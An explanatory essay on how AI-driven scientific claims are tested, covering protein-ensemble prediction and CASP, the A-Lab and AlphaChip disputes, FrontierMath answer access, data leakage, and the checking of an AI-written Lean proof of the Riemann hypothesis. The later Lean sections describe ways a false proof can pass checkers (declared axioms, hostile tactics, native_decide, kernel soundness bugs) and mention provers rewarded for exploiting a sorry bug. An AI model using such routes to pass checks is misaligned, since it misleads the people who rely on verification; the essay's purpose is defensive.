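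Both sets of experiments could be right. A network might use coevolution to choose between two shapes it learned in training. Shuffling the columns would then hurt its predictions, and so would removing one of the shapes from the training data. The CFold result matters more to anyone hoping to discover new shapes. It isn't conclusive, because CFold is a different network and may do worse than AlphaFold 2 on small groups of sequences. However, CFold did predict one shape each of RfaH and MAD2 from full alignments, so it isn't generally bad at these proteins.

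CFold can also predict shapes it has not memorised. Across a wider range of proteins, it correctly predicted 57% of the alternative shapes that Bryant and Noé had kept out of its training. Its successes were mostly small or moderate changes, such as one domain turning relative to another. In these cases most of the same amino acids stay in contact, so one set of coevolution clues fits both shapes, whereas in a fold switcher the contacts change.

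### Predicting the whole ensemble

AF-Cluster produces a collection of shapes but doesn't estimate how much time the protein spends in each. Microsoft Research's BioEmu is designed to do both. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes how BioEmu takes the sequence of a single protein chain and generates thousands of structures an hour on one graphics processor. Each structure is meant to be a random draw from the ensemble. If 30% of the draws have an open pocket, BioEmu estimates that the pocket is open 30% of the time.

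Lewis and colleagues first trained BioEmu on AlphaFold's predictions, processed to encourage varied shapes. They then trained it on simulations of thousands of proteins, covering more than 200 milliseconds of molecular motion, and finally on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability. BioEmu also uses part of AlphaFold 2 to process each sequence, so it could have inherited shapes that AlphaFold 2 had memorised. To check, the researchers trained another version on proteins unlike the test proteins, leaving out that part of AlphaFold 2, and it did about as well.

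The first test of BioEmu used about 100 proteins known to change shape. BioEmu found 83% of the measured structures for proteins with large domain movements. For proteins with hidden drug pockets, it found 86% of the shapes with a drug bound but only 56% of those without. A structure counted as found if at least 0.1% of the structures BioEmu generated came close to it, so BioEmu could pass while getting the proportions of the different shapes badly wrong.

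The other tests did examine proportions. BioEmu's free energies typically differed by less than 1 kcal/mol from those in long simulations, which take 10,000 to 100,000 times as long to run. Its errors were similarly small when compared with the measured stability of small proteins. This is good accuracy for the field, but an error of 1 kcal/mol can still change the proportions substantially. The normal KaiB in the mutation experiment was in its ground state 89% of the time, and an error of that size could turn this into 60% or 98%. A prediction that matches a simulation may also be wrong about the real protein, because simulations only approximate the forces. The tests don't cover how tightly a drug binds or how fast a protein changes shape, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out.

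Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested BioEmu independently in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*. Its predictions of which parts of a protein are flexible agreed well with simulations for 39 of 50 proteins. It was less accurate at predicting how often a protein takes each shape. The researchers ran it on ten proteins that change shape when they bind a small molecule, but left the molecule out, so the unbound shape should have been more common. BioEmu produced both shapes for nine of the ten, but most of its samples were closer to the bound shape.

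Zha and colleagues found the same imbalance in the PDB and in the archive of AlphaFold's predictions. Laboratories often measure one protein many times with different drugs attached, so most of its PDB entries may show the bound shape even if the protein rarely takes it in a cell. BioEmu seems to have partly learned how often biologists record a shape rather than how often the protein takes it. It also failed to distinguish mutations that drive cancer from harmless ones by their effect on the protein's ensemble of shapes.

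### Scoring without a single right answer

A blind test could show which of these methods find new shapes, but an ensemble is much harder to score than a structure.

If a laboratory has measured two distinct shapes of a protein, assessors can compare predictions with each of them in the usual way. If a program predicts a third, the prediction may be wrong, or it may match a real shape that no experiment has detected. Chakravarty and colleagues could examine this problem for PimA, a tuberculosis enzyme, because experiments and simulations together had revealed two stable shapes and two intermediate ones. Of AF-Cluster's roughly 1,400 predictions, 47% resembled one stable shape, 0.2% resembled the other, and none resembled the intermediates. About 53% resembled none of the four. For most proteins nobody has such a detailed list of shapes, so an assessor can't safely mark an unfamiliar one as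 an error.

Very flexible molecules may have no measured shape to compare a prediction with. Many experiments record only an average over all the molecules in a sample, and different mixtures of shapes can have the same average. Suppose an experiment measures the mean distance between the two ends of a protein as 30 ångströms. The distance might be 30 ångströms in every molecule, or 20 in half of them and 40 in the other half. A second kind of measurement that averages differently can rule out some possibilities, but usually many remain.

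Assessors therefore calculate what the experiment would have recorded if the predicted ensemble were correct, and compare that with the real data. This calculation introduces errors of its own. For example, to predict how a protein in solution scatters X-rays, assessors have to model the water around it, and a poor water model could make a good ensemble look bad.

### Ensembles in CASP

CASP first tried ensemble targets in 2022, with mixed results on a few molecules. The best result was for a protein in which a single mutation makes two copies exchange parts. Several groups predicted this arrangement, which nobody had seen before.

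The organisers wanted a larger and more representative set for CASP16 but only partly succeeded. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, ten targets had several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one of the five, a pore-forming protein called T1214. When a ligand binds to T1214, some strands of the protein's barrel-shaped wall bend inwards to touch it. But the PDB contained distant relatives of T1214 in a similar state, and all five targets had at least partial templates. The assessors could not easily tell whether the best groups had worked out the new shapes or adapted known ones, so CASP16 did not settle the dispute over memorisation.

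CASP16 also included, for the first time, a target with a continuous range of shapes. It was a flexible linker of six amino acids between two domains of a bacterial protein, in two versions with different sequences. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with the share of time the protein spends in each. The assessors compared the submissions with X-ray scattering data, which depend on the molecule's overall size and shape, and with an NMR measurement that depends on how the domains are oriented. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. The submissions that best fitted the X-ray data ranked poorly on the NMR data, so judging by only one of the experiments would have produced a misleading winner.

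For another target, the groups had to predict the cloud of water and ions around an RNA molecule. The assessors estimated the best possible score from the agreement between two independent cryo-electron microscopy studies of the cloud, and the predictions scored well below that estimate.

CASP17 expanded the category. Gaetano Montelione leads the assessors, who come from several institutions. The Protein Structure Prediction Center asked for targets with a few well-measured shapes and for targets with several kinds of lower-resolution data. For the second group, the assessors compare each submitted ensemble with all the available data, which should make it harder to do well by fitting the data from only one experiment.

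The 2020 announcement that structure prediction was largely solved was based on CASP, a test that could not detect whether a program had missed one of a protein's shapes. As Kryshtafovych and colleagues note, Anfinsen's original statement of the folding problem assumed that each sequence has one functional shape, and CASP's main score is based on the same assumption. If KaiB had been a target, a program could have got full marks by predicting whichever shape the laboratory had measured. The organisers limited their claim to "single, ordered, proteins", but that still includes KaiB, which is a single protein and is ordered in both of its shapes. For proteins like KaiB, later tests support only the weaker claim that AlphaFold usually finds one of the shapes, and not always the more stable one.

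## Disputed claims in fields without a blind test

People who argue about AlphaFold at least agree on what it predicted at CASP and how close it came, because the organisers had fixed the targets, hidden the answers and appointed the assessors beforehand. Most fields have no such arrangement, and the people who build a system usually also choose the test, run it and announce the result. Outsiders can check the claim only after publication, with whatever data they can get.

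### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, led by the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product by X-ray diffraction. Software interprets the measurement and picks the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, in 17 days. Human help brought the total to 43.

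The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed structures, looking for compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main archive of measured crystals. To find out what the robots had made, the team used software to refine a model of the expected crystal against the measured diffraction pattern, much as Helliwell did with his enzyme. Different mixtures of compounds can produce similar patterns, so a match doesn't prove that the expected compound is there.

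Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised A-Lab's analysis on X soon after publication. He and colleagues at Princeton then reviewed all 43 products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). They recovered the measurements by digitising the graphs in the A-Lab article's supplement. The recovered data were poorer than the originals, as they acknowledge, but good enough to fit again. They found at least one error in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes.

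| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common error concerns whether a crystal's atoms are ordered. If a crystal contains magnesium and nickel, each metal may have its own positions (ordered), or the two may be scattered at random over the same ones (disordered). The Materials Project includes only ordered structures, because its calculations can't put a quarter of a nickel atom at a position. A known disordered material can therefore appear in the database as an ordered one that seems new.

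One such target was Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>. The ordered crystal would give an extra diffraction peak at about 21 degrees, and A-Lab's sample had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fits a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures it changes almost in proportion to the composition. A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms should be about

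$$\frac{4.214-4.203}{4.214-4.172}\approx 0.26$$

The recipe had called for a quarter. The robots had apparently made what it specified, but chemists had studied that kind of mixture for years.

In other cases, diffraction can't distinguish a proposed new material from a known one. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of one lead, tin and antimony oxide have nearly identical patterns. Chemists reported the disordered version in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argue that a known material should be preferred when it explains the data equally well, and they conclude that A-Lab discovered no new materials. For compounds like this one, their analysis shows only that A-Lab had no evidence of a new material, not that none was present.

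Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he posted extra data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, but not of the claim about new materials, which depended on the analysis.

The team has since amended the article, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The new version counts 36 of 57 targets as made, with disordered versions of a target accepted as successes, and four as inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The article now describes the targets as "new to the lab", meaning that they were absent from the data used to train the recipe-writing software, and acknowledges earlier reports of the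 same or closely related compositions for many of them. A one-sentence summary on the article's page still refers to 41 novel compounds.

In the amended article, the team gives up most of its claim to novelty but still defends the syntheses. It refitted the patterns by hand and says that in all 36 cases a satisfactory fit requires the target compound. This is compatible with much of the criticism, because the known disordered material that the critics identify is often the same material that the team calls a "disordered version of the target". A-Lab lacked a definition of "new" fixed in advance and a judge from outside the team. The team could fairly easily have arranged a blind check by sending the raw patterns and the list of starting powders to a few crystallographers without saying which compound it hoped to see.

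### AlphaChip and the terms of a fair comparison

Designing a chip involves deciding where to place its large components, called macros. A bad arrangement lengthens the wires and makes the chip slower or causes it to use more power. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in Nature that a system trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, could place macros in under six hours. They called its layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the system AlphaChip.

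AlphaChip places macros one at a time and is rewarded for a low "proxy cost", a quick estimate of quality that combines wire length, density and congestion. The Nature article compared it with human designers, with an academic program called RePlAce and with simulated annealing, a 1980s method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. The main results covered five blocks of Google's own AI chips. Google has never released those blocks, so outsiders had neither the test cases nor the baseline layouts.

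*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the method at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers had to reverse-engineer two parts that Google had released only as compiled programs. On the designs they tested, annealing and commercial software did better than Google's code. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combines this study with an unpublished one by a second group at Google. Markov argued that the Nature article's integrity was "substantially undermined", and complained that it did not give the number, sizes or shapes of the macros.

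In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego group had not run their method. They said the group had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chip blocks before laying out a new one. They compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They also said the group had used much less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on old chip technology. The San Diego group then reran the study and published the results in late 2025 as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

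| | Nature article, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On 20 Google chip blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and the group's own |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes gathering experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or below | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

The San Diego group also doubled the suggested length of training. On the Ariane processor, the only design Google has made public, their run of the pre-trained AlphaChip reached a proxy cost of 0.761, where lower is better. Google's own published run had reached 0.787, so the group seems to have run the system properly. Annealing reached 0.750, which is close to a tie because repeated runs on a similar design varied by about 0.01. Annealing's lead was wider on some of the larger designs, such as BlackParrot, where it reached 0.878 against AlphaChip's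 0.970.

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three. But AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing in six of the nine. Human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final chip measurements in five of the six cases with large designs.

The rerun answers most of the rebuttal, but the two sides still haven't agreed on terms for a comparison, including how to count computing time. Cheng and colleagues put AlphaChip's use on BlackParrot at about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and under three for a commercial tool. Markov objects that the claim of six hours left out pre-training. Google can reasonably answer that it pre-trains once and uses the result on many chips, and that a better layout for a chip made in large numbers would justify a lot of computing.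 It could be fair either to count pre-training or to leave it out, but someone would have to choose before the results were in. CASP16's organisers handled a similar problem by asking every group for an extra prediction from the same sequence alignment.

The two sides have also published conflicting evidence about pre-training. Goldie and colleagues point to a test in the Nature article in which an untrained system needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. But Google had written in its instructions for the public code that training from scratch gave results as good as the article's or better. In the San Diego tests, pre-training saved little time on Ariane, but it did help on an enlarged version with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed. The San Diego group can't test the full claim, because it depends on learning from many varied chip blocks that Google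 owns.

Private data also complicate independent tests of AlphaChip. Google released its pre-trained model without the blocks it was trained on, so Markov notes that a test design might have been among them. This matters less for the 2025 results, since such leakage would have helped AlphaChip and it still mostly lost to annealing. Critics have to use public designs, which Goldie and colleagues call unrepresentative of modern chips. Goldie and colleagues also say the San Diego group did not send them the files needed to repeat its 2023 results, despite more than ten requests. The group has since published its code and data, but says some of the 2023 files can't be regenerated because a program used to prepare them gives different output each time.

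Google ran one blind comparison. In May 2020 its engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 chip blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made which layout. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. These margins would be unlikely by chance, and hiding the methods removed the most obvious source of favouritism. But Google chose the blocks, employed the judges and configured the rival tools, and its software licences prevent it from publishing the comparison in full, so outsiders can't rescore it as they could a CASP round.

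Goldie and colleagues also cite Google's use of AlphaChip layouts for 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chips and 25 in a later one. Google seems unlikely to put bad layouts into such expensive products to protect a research article, so this is good evidence that the layouts are usable. It is much weaker evidence about whether annealing or a newer commercial tool would have done as well.

Nature tried to settle the dispute. In September 2023 it added a note telling readers that the article's performance claims had been called into question, and it began a second round of peer review. A commentary that had introduced the article in the same issue was retracted by its author. A year later Nature removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote a message in which an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting", while Markov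 thinks the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. Google and DeepMind did not provide benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

Almost everyone who has studied the question closely has a stake in it. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip was said to beat. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and co-wrote the unpublished Google study that he presented as a separate evaluation. A former Google employee also alleged fraud in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator says the employee admitted having no evidence. The two sides tested different versions of the system on different chips, which can explain their disagreement over performance without fraud.

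By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the Nature results by outsiders. The public evidence now favours the critics' view that AlphaChip does not beat well-tuned older methods on public designs. Only Google can check whether it beat them on Google's own chips in 2020. To settle that kind of question, a neutral organisation would need a few modern designs that neither side had seen, and each side would run its own system on them within an agreed budget.

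### FrontierMath and access to the answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI began publishing results on it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, each with an answer that a computer can check, and Epoch kept nearly all of them secret to keep them out of training data. At launch the best models solved under 2%. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25%.

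OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch acknowledged this in a revised version of its paper the day OpenAI announced o3, but most people, including some of the mathematicians who had written problems, learned of it in January 2025. Epoch then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors, and began completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

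Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a developer with access could benefit in other ways, such as by choosing the version of a model that did best on them. Keeping the problems secret protected the test against accidental leaks through the internet but not against OpenAI, the entrant with the most to gain. OpenAI had also run the test itself. DeepMind gained neither advantage from its gift to CASP.

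Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10% of the problems, compared with 25% in OpenAI's test in December 2024. The gap is poor evidence of leakage, because the model, the computing budget and the set of problems all differed between the two tests. Comparing one model's scores on shared and withheld problems is a better check. Epoch did this in January 2026 for GPT-5.2 Pro on the benchmark's hardest tier. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 it did not. The withheld problems may have been easier, but the result gives no sign that access inflated the score. It doesn't confirm the 25% score, which came from a different model before the withheld set was ready.

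### Leakage that re-analysis uncovered

A-Lab, AlphaChip and FrontierMath attracted critics because they were famous. Most machine-learning results get much less scrutiny, and Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of data leakage gives some idea of what goes unnoticed. The journal version, published in 2023, lists 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, slightly fewer than the 2022 version. A list on the project's website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by 2024. Nobody has checked a random sample of papers, so these counts of known cases don't show how common leakage is.

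Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage, in three groups. In the first, researchers fail to separate the training data from the test data. Some have no test set, some have the same record in both sets, and some use the whole data set to select variables or fill in missing values before they split it. In the second group, the model receives information that it would not have in real use or that gives away the answer. For example, one model for predicting high blood pressure used whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

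In the third group, the test data don't represent the cases the researchers want to predict. A model may train on events that happened after the ones it is tested on, or the test set may include patients whose other records are in the training data. Researchers may also leave out the difficult cases. AlphaFold's developers guarded against a problem of this kind by removing test proteins that closely resembled the training data.

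Kapoor and Narayanan tested how much leakage matters by re-analysing research that predicts civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted risk factors. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 12 papers that compared it with complex machine-learning models. Four claimed that the complex models predicted wars much better, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the test records contained information about the outcomes. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

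Reviewers would have had trouble spotting this from the four papers alone, because the errors were in the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan could find them only because the researchers had shared both. Researchers who publish their materials, as A-Lab's team did, are therefore more likely to have their errors found through re-analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with each paper, explaining why they believe each type of leakage is absent. This should catch honest mistakes, but readers would still need the code and data to verify the answers.

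## How a computer-checked proof is verified

Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors in research on civil wars because the researchers had shared their code and data. A proof written in Lean is itself code, so publishing that code shares the whole proof, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can check every step.

Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof with a four-page note but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. In the note, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean and Mathlib communities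 certified the proof the next day, using a method that didn't require anyone to read all 17 million lines.

### What Lean checks

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. This short Lean theorem states and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
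  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if two natural numbers, *m* and *n*, are each twice some number, then *m* + *n* is also twice some number. The last three lines are the proof. They use the numbers *a* and *b* from the assumptions to give *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, and `omega` does the remaining algebra.

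`omega` is a Lean tactic, a program that searches for part of a proof. Tactics can be large and complicated, and some have bugs. These bugs do little harm, because a tactic has to write out the steps it finds, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of Lean's logic and rejects any that break them. The kernel checks steps from a person or an AI model in the same way, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

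Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which every object has a type. For instance, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the objects of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that its type is the statement being proved.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as the same, like 1 and 13 hours on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection that isn't empty. Most mathematicians learned to build mathematics from sets, while Lean builds it from types. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them with a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate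 set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also showed how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets.

Few people prove theorems from the axioms alone. Most build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Human experts check what goes into it.

Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

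### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post lists four questions to ask when someone says a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

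**Is the statement right?** The code for the Riemann proof consists of 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that the whole claim sits in two of them. The main theorem uses Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. In ordinary notation, the definition requires that for every complex number *s*,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for all}\ n\in\mathbb{N},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

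Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros encode how the primes are distributed. The second condition excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which were already known. The third excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the condition keeps this value from affecting the hypothesis.

Small details like these can cause a misformalization, a formal statement that doesn't say what the original statement says. Buzzard gives the example of writing Fermat's Last Theorem as "*a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>* for all natural numbers with *n* ≥ 3". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this version is false. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A misformalization that is too easy to prove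 is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem applies only to natural numbers *a* and *b* with *a* − *b* < 0. Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so the condition never holds, and the theorem is trivially true whatever its conclusion.

One check is whether the code compiles. When Lean compiles a library, it runs the tactics and passes the results to the kernel. Compiling can require a very large machine. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he finished only after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had told the company that he could make no claims about its work until he had compiled it. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, and all got the same file when they exported it.

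A computer-checked proof may not prove the statement it appears to prove, because someone could hide a trick in a 17-million-line library. For example, they could leave the text of the Riemann hypothesis unchanged but redefine the zeta function to always equal 1. That function has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be trivially true.

A program called comparator guards against this. Someone whom readers trust writes a challenge file, which states the theorem and has the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. The claimant supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the program then does the following:

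1. It builds the challenge and exports it as a plain record of definitions and theorems.
2. It does the same with the solution, inside a sandbox that stops the claimant's code from changing other files.
3. It checks that the theorem, and everything its statement depends on, is identical in the two exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

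The third step would catch the false zeta function. But if a user compiles the solution before running comparator, hostile code in the solution could alter the challenge file, and comparator would then check the wrong statement.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second, independent program showed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files are byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

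A proof can compile in Lean without being valid, because Lean runs the claimant's own code during compilation. A hostile tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones. The communities therefore checked the exported proof, which is only data and can't run code.

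Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a log of his checks on the day of the announcement.

| Check | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Listing the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Replaying every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
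| lean4lean, another independent kernel | All modules accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche, a kernel with its own proof of correctness | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it didn't support a kind of definition the proof contained, so Sutherland used a newer version. Such a failure isn't evidence against a proof, but very large AI-written proofs can evidently go beyond what a checker's developers planned for.

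Five days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that, in a five-hour run, comparator confirmed its statements and six kernels accepted it. He had to run comparator without its sandbox because his university's computers don't allow it, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The rewrite makes it even less likely that the proof passed by accident, since an error in the original would have had to survive a rewrite that cut more than 99% of the lines.

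### How a false proof can pass

The simplest way to get a false theorem past the kernel is to assume it. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the theorem does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` reveals such assumptions by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. It also reveals gaps in a proof, because Lean records each `sorry` as a use of the axiom `sorryAx`.

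In April 2025 Wang Jingting noticed gaps in proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. Niels Voss recounts the episode in a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. DeepSeek had used Lean 4.9.0, which had a bug in `apply?`, a tactic that searches for a theorem to use. When the search failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` and gave no warning. Some of the proofs in DeepSeek's paper relied on this bug, so they proved nothing. The kernel had worked correctly, and `#print axioms` would have revealed the problem.

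Probably no one at DeepSeek intended this. Developers often train such models by rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, which also reinforces proofs that pass because of a bug. Others in the Lean community discussed this danger within days of Wang's discovery.

The security company Trail of Bits found an inconsistency in Lean that let it "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece starts far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut lets a proof rely on the result of a compiled program. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the shortcut to prove that it wasn't. These results contradict each other, and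 any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof. But `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom, because Lean adds one whenever a proof uses the shortcut. The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But the Riemann theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so their proofs can't have used the shortcut.

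### Bugs in the kernel

Listing axioms doesn't help if the kernel has a soundness bug, which means it accepts a wrong step. Mario Carneiro found one in May 2025 while writing lean4lean, and developers fixed two more within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the July bugs with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel. People who used comparator were safe because it checks an exported copy of the proof.

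The second was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's account of the episode. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are definitions such as "a tree is a list of smaller trees". Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

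This bug could be exploited even through comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda did not have the same bug but had recently had a different one. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

Running several checkers protects much better against mistakes than against attacks. Two checkers written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share the same bug, so at least one will almost certainly reject a proof with an honest error. But an attacker can look for a separate bug in each checker.

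Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean if the real proof was too difficult. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the concern theoretical because he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. DeepSeek's proofs are a partial counterexample because they relied on a bug, but the bug was not in the kernel, and the model may have learned to write them without anything like a plan to cheat. Still, the same models that write proofs have become very good at finding bugs, so it is reasonable to prepare for the possibility.

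### A checker with a proof of its own

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In July 2026, while on leave, he began looking for a checker that could never accept a proof of a false statement. His first version translated every step of a proof into set theory and justified it there. This worked for a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made the checker too slow, so he abandoned it.

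His next checker, con-leche, avoids that work because it comes with a general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. In outline, the argument gives each Lean expression *e* a set [*e*] as its meaning. It then shows that if con-leche accepts *e* as an object of type *t*, the set [*e*] is a member of the set [*t*]. A proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, and `False` has no proofs, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted some *p* as a proof of `False`, then

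$$[p]\in[\texttt{False}]=\varnothing$$

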